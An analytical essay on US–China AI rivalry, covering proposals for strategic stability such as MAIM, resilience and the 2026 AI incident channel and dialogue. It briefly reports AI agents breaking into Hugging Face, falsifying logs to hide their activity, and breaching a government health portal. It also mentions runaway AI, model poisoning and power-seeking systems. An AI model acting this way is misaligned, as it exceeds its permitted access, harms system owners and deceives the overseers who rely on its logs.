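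Other contributors to the 2025 collection support parts of this view. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, and think uncertainty about any lead will discourage drastic action. Mueller assumes that armed forces and large economies will need more than a few years to use AGI widely.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose suddenly during 2026, which gives some reason to doubt Mazarr's argument. But success at computer puzzles is weak evidence of how soon a country could build better weapons, and the slow pace of factory construction still supports the argument. Cyberattack may be the greatest exception, because a new ability needs no factory and could be ready for use almost at once.

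Slow progress could also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the riskiest time is the period before AGI arrives, when neither government knows how far the other has got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. But companies and armed forces both have reasons to keep their best work secret, so a race may not be open. Miles Brundage, another contributor, answers that speed is dangerous because it makes developers careless about safety. Mazarr's case is stronger than Kreps's on preventive war specifically. Uncertainty can lead to mistakes, but it also makes a government less confident that an attack is necessary or would work.

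Mazarr worries more about a series of smaller emergencies, such as a criminal using AI to make a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns that governments may increasingly mistake such failures for hostile acts. An accident could then cause a crisis unrelated to either side's long-term plans.

### What Americans and Chinese expect

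Leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, right or wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Exercises are only a rough guide to real decisions, but this result fits the commitment problem well, because participants who expected a larger shift in power were less willing to wait.

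The belief that advanced AI would give a decisive advantage is common in the United States. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. Lovely reports in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that a commission advising Congress made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation in 2024. The commission does not set policy, and American views vary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor, though it still described AI as a race with China.

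The clearest official Chinese statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, in which the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. It suggests that the cautious wording may mean Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to reach AGI. The passage takes up less than half a sentence in the 140-page document, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

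The statement is harder to interpret because the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that "general-purpose AI" was a reasonable reading when Beijing used the phrase in 2017 but no longer is, because the new plan mentions large general-purpose models separately. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further, citing local AGI programmes that began in 2020 and national targets from August 2025. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, however, finds that the government is still concentrating on nearer-term uses of AI. A government can do that and pursue AGI at the same time, and its spending would be better evidence of its priorities than its wording.

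Chinese scholars describe a less dramatic competition than many Americans do. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, says the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and relies on a few companies to reach it by building better models. He says China treats AGI as a kind of infrastructure to spread through the economy. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although his essay appeared three months after the plan. He may have written it earlier or understood the phrase in its older sense.

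Scholars like Lu do not speak for the government, and those who write in English for foreign readers may want to make China look less threatening. But foreign researchers have reported similar views among Chinese advisers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of the influential advisers doubted that AGI was close. They also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Their article predates the plan, so it is not conclusive evidence of what Beijing thinks now. In August 2026, CNAS considered four interpretations of China's aims and concluded that a messy, still-developing mix of all four fitted best.

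If Chinese leaders share their advisers' doubts about AGI, they have little reason to start a war over an American lead. The greater danger may be that US officials mistake ordinary Chinese progress for a rush to build AGI. CNAS recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Chinese planners who read that advice could reasonably conclude that their labs might become targets.

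Chinese expectations could also change quickly. American AI companies have commercial reasons to describe AGI as overwhelmingly powerful, and Mueller warns that such claims can frighten a rival as well as attract investors. Washington might not notice such a change, because a Chinese government that began to fear a decisive American lead would be unlikely to say so in a published plan.

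## What kind of stability could last while dependencies keep changing?

The United States and China already avoid some measures because each can hurt the other. AI could weaken that restraint by changing what each country needs and how strong it expects to become. Analysts have proposed four broad ways to keep the rivalry stable: preserving economic dependence, threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, making each country harder to hurt, and developing AGI faster and more openly.

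### Four tests

The disputes since 2022 suggest four tests for any such arrangement:

- Changing dependence: does it still work after one country finds a substitute for something it used to buy from the other?
- Credibility: would a government really carry out its threats, given what they would cost its own people?
- Visibility: can each side see when the other has crossed a line?
- Coverage: does it deal with accidents, and with third parties such as allies, companies and criminals?

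China's rare earth controls will work less well once American companies can buy magnets elsewhere. Washington backed away from high tariffs on Canada partly because Americans would have paid for them. Promises not to distil a rival's models are hard to check. No government ordered the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents.

Visibility matters most when the threats are violent, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to reach superintelligence may start a war, whereas wrongly accusing the rival of delaying export licences may start a trade dispute.

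### Mutual economic vulnerability

Sun (2026), in *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit*, argues that fear of economic retaliation now restrains the United States and China, much as fear of nuclear retaliation restrained the superpowers in the Cold War. He calls this "mutually assured economic destruction", a concept James Dobbins and colleagues raised in 2011. If one country imposes new tariffs or export controls, the other can answer with tariffs, export controls or financial sanctions, an ability Sun compares to a nuclear second strike. He thinks nuclear weapons still discourage full-scale war but have little effect on everyday disputes over trade and technology.

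In Sun's account, both governments learned restraint from several rounds of escalation. They saw how much damage they could do and how much they would suffer in return, so their restraint does not depend on trusting each other.

In *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, Xu (2026) defends a similar idea he calls "mutually assured economic pain". Xu, a senior fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, points out that the two economies share production systems, innovation networks and financial markets. A government that cut these links would hurt its own companies, consumers and investors. He claims that trade makes an escalating conflict more expensive, not that it guarantees peace.

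The best evidence for this view is that in 2025 both governments raised tariffs above 100 percent, then lowered them within weeks. The threats are credible because each side has already carried some of them out. A threat of a complete cut-off is less credible because it would harm the country that ordered it far more than smaller measures would.

The main objection is that both governments are trying to escape the dependence that restrains them. Suppose each expects a new restriction to win it concessions worth $50 billion and retaliation to cost it $90 billion, so neither imposes one. Five years later, China has replaced most American chips, and American retaliation would cost it only $30 billion. China would now gain $20 billion by imposing a restriction, while the United States would still lose $40 billion. If both countries had cut their exposure to $30 billion, both would have a reason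 to impose restrictions, but each round of retaliation would do only a third as much damage as before. Uneven progress is worse for the country that remains more dependent, because its rival can put pressure on it without much fear of retaliation.

Sun accepts that restraint could weaken if one side became much less exposed and kept its leverage over the other, but he argues that the two countries' supply chains are too intertwined to separate fully any time soon. He advises Washington to replace only suppliers that threaten its security, and to stay dependent where mutual exposure discourages escalation. New technologies may also create new dependencies, for instance on Chinese robot parts, though the two countries would not necessarily depend on each other equally.

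Sun's advice would be hard to follow, because governments most want to end the dependencies that restrain them most. American defence contractors will have to stop buying Chinese magnets in January 2027, and Beijing has kept Chinese companies from getting American chips they wanted. The two countries could go on trading toys and soybeans for decades, but neither government would be very afraid of losing that trade.

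Xu's own counterexample raises a similar difficulty, since extensive energy trade between Europe and Russia did not prevent the war in Ukraine. Xu explains that the dependence was lopsided, largely confined to one sector and easy to use as a weapon. He considers the US-China relationship safer because it is broader. But the pressure that mattered most in 2025 came from a few kinds of metal and magnet, which China used as leverage despite the breadth of the relationship.

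Tariffs and published export rules are easy to see, though slow licensing is not. A bigger weakness is that economic retaliation cannot deter an AI system that nobody ordered to attack. It also often hurts other countries, such as those in Southeast Asia whose data centres serve Chinese customers. Sun also worries that members of Congress could provoke a crisis by visiting Taiwan or supporting larger arms sales, whatever the president wanted.

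For the longer term, Sun puts more hope in what he calls "order succession", in which China would gradually take on a larger role in the international institutions that the United States built, while Washington withdrew from some of them. Beijing would then have less reason to overturn the system. This arrangement could survive a change in who supplies chips or metals, but it depends on both governments' attitudes to institutions. It would also do little to prevent a crisis over an AI breakthrough next year.

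### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments could instead aim their threats at AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls its version of this approach mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The expectation of sabotage should deter every country from trying. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

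*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate. A government could begin with cyberattacks, move on to "model poisoning" (corrupting a model so that it works badly), and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supply chains.

The best argument for MAIM is that it needs little trust and addresses the fear behind preventive war. A declining country that expects to lose everything once its rival has superintelligence could delay the rival's project instead of starting a war. Both countries could also want to stop a project if its developers were losing control of it. And the threat of sabotage does not depend on trade, so it would remain even if the United States no longer needed Chinese magnets.

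*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr has since restated the objections. He doubts that either country could hit enough targets without nuclear weapons or know when to attack. He also warns that the threat of attack could encourage a country to hurry, because reaching superintelligence first might let it block the attack. Each side would also watch the other with near paranoia, and either might attack by mistake.

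Mazarr adds that MAIM turns Cold War deterrence upside down, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this criticism. They consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, and the options they describe start with covert cyberattacks, so a government would not have to choose between bombing hundreds of sites and doing nothing. They also say MAIM already describes the situation the AI powers are in. If they are right, rejecting it as a policy would not remove the danger, because frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway.

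Their answer makes the threat more credible but weaker. Suppose a successful cyberattack delays a project by two months. Two attacks a year would slow the project by a third, so 12 months of remaining work would take 18. Stopping it completely would require a successful attack every two months, and after each one the target would repair the weakness that let the attackers in. Cyberattacks might therefore allow time for negotiations without permanently preventing anyone from reaching superintelligence.

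They also do nothing to solve the problem of visibility. Suppose an intelligence agency reviews its rival's projects 1,000 times, and 20 of those reviews happen during a real bid for dominance. If the agency recognises 90 percent of real bids and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other reviews, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong, even though it judged most reviews correctly. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

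Governments would find it difficult even to agree on what counts as a bid. They might choose the point at which AI does most of the research needed to improve AI, but they would have no reason to pick one percentage over another. Anthropic's figures for this also come from its own models' ratings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AGI development is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it happens inside commercial clouds.

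*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more open to the idea. It agrees that each side would need enough visibility and enough ability to commit sabotage, but notes that governments could increase both. But when a company protects its models from thieves, it also protects them from a rival government's saboteurs, so under MAIM, better security could look like preparation for a bid to dominate.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two further problems. MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there is always a chance that one of them has missed the message. It is also likely to be temporary, because hardware and methods keep improving. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous project fell by half each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, and a government would find the smaller site much harder to locate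 and attack. MAIM could therefore survive a change in trade, but it might not survive this kind of technical progress.

The same paper also warns that countries living under constant threat of sabotage might want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals. Training systems this way might make them more likely to seek power for themselves. The paper acknowledges that an AGI race without deterrence would also increase the risk of escalation, so rejecting MAIM would not make the race safe.

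MAIM could apply to some accidents, since a government could disable a foreign project that was out of control. But rivals would have to notice the problem in time, and the project's owners might mistake the intervention for a hostile attack. If the project used chips rented abroad, sabotage could also damage a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Indonesia.

### Making both countries harder to hurt

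*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for several possible futures without trying to control the pace of AI. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with enough weapons left to respond. The two main parts of the proposed strategy are making US AI companies, data centres and supporting systems more resilient, and developing ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons.

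Rideout aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to leave American leaders with more choices once advanced AI exists. It is not a plan for reaching AGI first or for slowing it down. Part of its appeal is that it does not require a correct forecast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects of AGI on international relations are very hard to predict, since both the technology and societies' responses are unknown.

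Mazarr proposes a broader alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- Restraint and reassurance: the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- Better intelligence: the United States follows Chinese AI progress closely and improves its ability to identify accidents, misuse and the source of attacks.
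- Continued investment: the United States stays close enough to the leaders in AI that it never feels desperate.
- Resilience: it disperses, hides and protects its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society to keep working through serious disruption.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to prevent an attack on AI development. A country can make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive than attacking. Rideout, which Mueller co-wrote, relies mainly on the first. Mazarr's plan uses all three, because he also wants reassurance and the ability to retaliate after any first strike.

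Resilience could prevent some wars without making the two countries equally strong. In the earlier example of a preventive war, the declining country had a 70 percent chance of winning now and a 10 percent chance later. Fighting was worth 1.13 to it and waiting was worth 1.00. If better protection lowered its chance of winning now to 60 percent, fighting would be worth only 0.94. Waiting would be the better choice at any chance below about 63 percent, so even modest protection can matter when a government is close to attacking.

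This approach also works when threats are hard to foresee. An American electricity company with spare transformers can recover from a Chinese cyberattack, a criminal's attack or a storm. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could become a source of strength if AI accidents are common. He considers scenarios with different levels of damage from AI and suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could eventually become decisive. A country that recovered faster could keep using AI while its rival was still repairing the damage.

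Spare capacity is expensive, and a company that keeps chips and generators in reserve may lose business to one that uses everything it has. Governments would probably have to pay for some of the spare capacity or require it by law. The United States would also have to buy some of the equipment from China. A reserve of transformers would make the country less vulnerable, but Beijing could stop the sales before the transformers arrived.

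A second problem is that resilience can frighten a rival, as missile defences did in the Cold War. If the United States no longer feared economic retaliation or cyberattacks, China might expect it to become more aggressive. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to counter AI-enabled weapons could add to that fear, because China might not be able to tell a defensive system from preparation for an attack.

The best reply is that most forms of resilience do not affect nuclear deterrence. A spare power line or a better-protected hospital network would not stop a Chinese missile. Washington could concentrate on measures like these and avoid systems that threaten China's nuclear forces. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree on features, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that distinguish military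 AI from civilian AI. Companies that joined would gain access to valuable government contracts. These features might ease fears about particular systems, but each government would have to trust that its rival was not labelling military AI as civilian.

The third objection applies mainly to Mazarr. A promise not to attack a rival's AI projects runs into the commitment problem, because nobody could enforce it if one side later became desperate. Mazarr agrees that promises alone would not be enough, and intends the other three parts of his plan to reduce the temptation to break them. His plan also depends on progress being gradual, as he expects. If one country suddenly gained overwhelming military abilities, spare data centres would not protect the other for long.

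Both proposals are mostly advice to Washington. For the rivalry to become more stable, China's systems would also need to be harder to attack, including the data centres its companies rent abroad. Otherwise, American leaders might see an opportunity to strike first.

### Would faster development bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps's case for a faster and more open race starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. A country that builds weapons to protect itself may look as if it is preparing to attack, so its rival builds more weapons, and both end up less secure. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

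Kreps thinks that AGI could reduce such misunderstandings once it arrived. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis before acting, for example to estimate how sanctions would affect the country that imposed them, or how likely a blockade was to draw in other states. She imagines separate systems, built by governments and companies, that follow common rules for testing assumptions and presenting results, rather than a single system run by the United Nations that both countries use. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences of an action could help rivals negotiate.

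The strongest part of her argument is that a shorter period of uncertainty gives governments less time to make a terrible mistake. But whether speed helps depends on how much it raises the risk each year. If the risk of war were 2 percent a year until AGI arrives, the total risk would be about 33 percent over 20 years and about 10 percent over five. If the faster race raised the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total over five years would be about 34 percent, slightly more than over 20 years at the slower pace.

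Miles Brundage gives reasons to expect that it would add a lot. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. By 2025, outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes waited many months before releasing one. Maturing safety procedures may explain some of that change, but Brundage thinks competition explains some of it too.

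Kreps's argument also assumes that leading governments and companies can see enough of one another's test results and computing power to follow one another's progress. Yet she admits that a country that revealed its work while its rival did not could put itself at a disadvantage. China, for instance, might decide that secrecy offered a better chance of getting ahead. She proposes building openness in small steps that the other side can check, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use.

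Those steps would be useful at any pace of AI development. If openness is what reduces misunderstanding, governments could be open without racing. Faster development would also make the shift in power more sudden, which could give the losing side a stronger reason to fight. During a crisis, a country is unlikely to trust a forecast from its rival's AI system, particularly if acting on it would mean backing down.

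Kreps recognises that AI systems can give confident but false answers, and that one such error could lead to others as officials relied on it. She wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on what to do when the systems fail. This would broaden what her proposal covers, but faster AI development would leave armed forces less time for those tests.

Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The rapid progress of 2026 makes her timeline look less likely, but it has not yet proved him right. If he is right, AI will advance as quickly as Kreps wanted, though perhaps without the openness she also wanted.

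### What Root's games predict

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study how the choices of the United States and China depend on each other. A payoff is what a country gains or loses from a particular pair of choices. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither country could do better by changing only its own.

Root begins with the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. In the original, two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In Root's version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

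The following invented payoffs show why. If both countries cooperate, each gets 3. If only one sabotages the other, the saboteur gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both sabotage, each gets 1. Sabotage therefore raises the United States' payoff from 3 to 4 if China cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if China sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of striking first. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. His result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Suppose that after one betrayal, both countries sabotage each other for ever. With the payoffs above, cooperation can last if each country values the next round at least a third as much as the present one:

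(4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 1) = 1/3

A wonder weapon could make cooperation harder to sustain. If it raised the payoff for a successful betrayal from 4 to 10, cooperation would last only if the countries valued the next round at least 78 percent as much as the present one. And if the weapon let one country win for good, the other could never punish it. That would also undermine mutual economic vulnerability, which depends on both sides expecting more rounds.

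Root's last model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, loss of control over AI, and the spread of dangerous systems. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation, and how strongly they do so depends on whether one country's restraint makes both safer. In the table, a country that chooses sabotage also rushes its own AI work, which creates an expected loss of 1.5 for both countries.

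| Choices | No shared danger | One rushed project creates the whole danger | Each rushed project adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one chooses sabotage | 4 for the saboteur, 0 for the victim | 2.5 for the saboteur, −1.5 for the victim | 2.5 for the saboteur, −1.5 for the victim |
| Both choose sabotage | 1 each | −0.5 each | −2 each |
| Equilibrium | Both choose sabotage | Either both cooperate or both choose sabotage | Both cooperate |

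When one rushed project creates the whole danger, the game becomes a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to leave. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that both players in such a game prefer to cooperate if each is confident that the other will. Reassurance and visibility could then be enough to keep the peace. They would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would defect even if it were sure the other would cooperate.

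*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model, the winner of the AGI race dominates completely, and a country that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe because its rival goes ahead. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the peace. For a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile, the prize must be at least

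(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a fixed cost. If π is 90 percent, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth about 12. Doubling the damage raises that to about 23, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the paper's AGI race, expecting a worse disaster makes no difference to the decision.

This conclusion assumes that one country's restraint is useless. If two rushed projects each had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 36 percent, and stopping one would lower it to 20 percent. A government might still choose to race, but it would have a selfish reason to hesitate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and allows the losses from a race to exceed the benefits of winning. It finds that pausing serves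 a state's own interests once those losses pass certain levels. In the example above, that happens when the expected loss from a rushed project is greater than 1.

Root's results do not clearly favour any of the four proposals. His first game predicts the sort of sabotage that MAIM threatens, but this leaves both countries worse off, and adding first strikes makes the outcome worse. His last game gives some support to cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to prevent that spread, but the result fits Mazarr's plan better because Mazarr combines cooperation on shared dangers with a promise not to attack.

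Resilience could also change the payoffs. If better protection cut a lone saboteur's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and raised its victim's from 0 to 2, each country would do better by cooperating whatever its rival did, even without fear of a catastrophe. This result comes from the invented numbers and is not one of Root's findings, but it shows how a country could make sabotage less attractive without threatening anyone.

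### Choosing between the proposals

Governments cannot simply adopt all these ideas together. Replacing Chinese magnets would make the United States more resilient but weaken the fear of economic harm that now restrains it. Stronger computer security would protect American laboratories and make MAIM harder to enforce.

Economic vulnerability can restrain both countries during the years they need to replace each other's supplies, and they can use those years to protect their power grids, data centres and hospitals. The danger would be greatest if one country finished much earlier than the other. Resilience seems the best long-term foundation for stability because it depends least on accurate intelligence or on who is ahead, but it would still need support from nuclear deterrence and some cooperation on accidents.

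| Proposal | Changing dependence | Credibility | Visibility | Coverage of accidents and third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual economic vulnerability | Weak; restraint fades as countries find substitutes | Strong for limited restrictions, weaker for a complete cut-off | Good for published rules, poor for slow licensing | Weak |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Survives changes in trade, but not necessarily cheaper and smaller AI projects | Moderate for cyberattacks, weak for large military strikes | Weak; no clear threshold for attacking | Partial; could stop a runaway project but might start a conflict |
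| Rideout | Strong once protection is in place; some equipment comes from China | Needs few threats | Works with imperfect information | Good for accidents; limited for allies |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Strong if progress is gradual | Moderate; promises of restraint are hard to enforce | Moderate; needs good intelligence but no single threshold | Good for accidents and criminals; depends on cooperation |
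| Faster, more open development | Weak; a sudden shift could frighten the losing side | Needs no threats, but promises of openness may fail | Good only if both countries reveal their progress | Weak; haste leaves less time for safety tests |

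## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements limits what either country may build or provides for inspections. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their agreements, and the accounts do not always match.

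### Human control of weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these agreements in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither gave up much, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. The agreement still allows AI to influence the decision. An AI warning system could mistake harmless sensor readings for an attack, and a president with a few minutes to respond might have little other information.

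After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent described a broader agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military operations. Even Bessent's version might not cover a small cyberattack or an act of sabotage, which Karl Mueller considers harder to deter than a large attack.

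### A dialogue with two names

The two leaders probably agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Xiao and colleagues write that they did, and the dialogue met four months later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. It was advertising gains for American workers and farmers, which may explain the omission.

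*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. According to the official Chinese list of results in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Li, 2026), the two sides would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a separate channel for AI incidents.

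Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House described much the same agreement but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not restrict the talks to systems that far exceed human abilities. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence".

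Trump was not seeking limits on AI when he went into the September summit. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. By November he was saying both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

UDN reported on 21 November that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November. Three days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Both reports predate the session, so they don't show whether it took place. The trade negotiators run the dialogue, so it could stop if the trade truce collapses in January.

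In Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive, strategically stable relationship", according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Washington had not published its own account at the time of that report. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese list from September includes both leaders' plans to attend but no agenda on AI. The truce ends weeks after the summit, so trade may take up most of the leaders' time there.

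### How an incident channel could work

The channel is the most practical of these agreements, but the September texts do not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

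Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both leaders told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, also calls for reporting deadlines and consequences for a government that fails to report.

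A government may not know about an incident in time to report it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

The other government also has to believe the report. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attack from American computers was an accident, and expects Washington to claim an accident after every real one and after 80 percent of deliberate attacks. The claim should then raise Beijing's estimate only to about 35 percent. If Washington instead hands over technical records that it would share after every accident but after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, the estimate should rise to about 81 percent. A useful channel therefore has to carry evidence, some of which companies and intelligence agencies will want to keep secret.

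### Two meanings of strategic stability

Xi uses "strategic stability" to describe the whole relationship, whereas the term's older meaning mainly concerns nuclear first strikes. In his formula, reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, cooperation is the mainstay, competition stays within proper limits, and the two sides manage their differences. Wu Xinbo told Global Times that how the United States handles Taiwan directly affects strategic stability.

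As Xi uses the term "strategic stability", Beijing can say that an arms sale to Taiwan or the November chip rule threatens it. Neither would count as a threat in the older sense unless it made a nuclear attack more tempting. China's growing nuclear arsenal fits the older sense much better. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. American officials want China to join a successor to New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026.

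The Trump administration has not kept to the older meaning either. Its May fact sheet put the phrase at the top of a list of mostly commercial deals and based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", the language of its tariff policy. By September both governments had added "respect", a common term in Chinese diplomacy. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi's framework was meant to extend the trade truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. The truce has lasted so far, but Washington tightened its chip controls in November.

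The declaration that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen uses "strategic stability" in a sense closer to the nuclear one. The full text, published in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), commits the three countries to maintaining strategic stability and starting a dialogue on nuclear risks. That is a change for Beijing, which had resisted discussing denuclearisation with Washington and Moscow for years. But the declaration does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the dialogue will cover AI systems that could help find submarines or disrupt launch orders.

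### Where the two countries' interests overlap

Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND asked in 2025 where AGI would give the United States and China reasons to cooperate. They considered five problems: sudden "wonder weapons", large shifts in power, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and general instability.

The first two mostly encourage competition, because one country's gain is the other's loss. The two countries' interests overlap more on amateurs and uncontrolled AI, since a pathogen or a runaway system could harm both wherever it came from. Instability encourages both cooperation and competition, because neither government wants an accidental war, but either might accept some risk of one to avoid falling behind.

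The agreements largely provide a channel for communicating about accidents and set no limits on new weapons. Even governments that fear the same danger may disagree about the remedy. For example, keeping a dangerous model away from amateurs may mean not publishing its weights, which would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones because Chinese companies rely on open-weight models to compete abroad. Washington also worries that sharing safety research could help China use powerful AI sooner by making it easier to control.

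Testing may be easier to discuss because Washington and Beijing could compare general methods without revealing their best models. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release.

### The AI cartel and the problem of checking

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's "AI cartel", from the volume by Perry World House and RAND, is meant to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. If watermarks or distinct hardware made the difference clear, a rival would have less reason to treat every new commercial model as a weapon.

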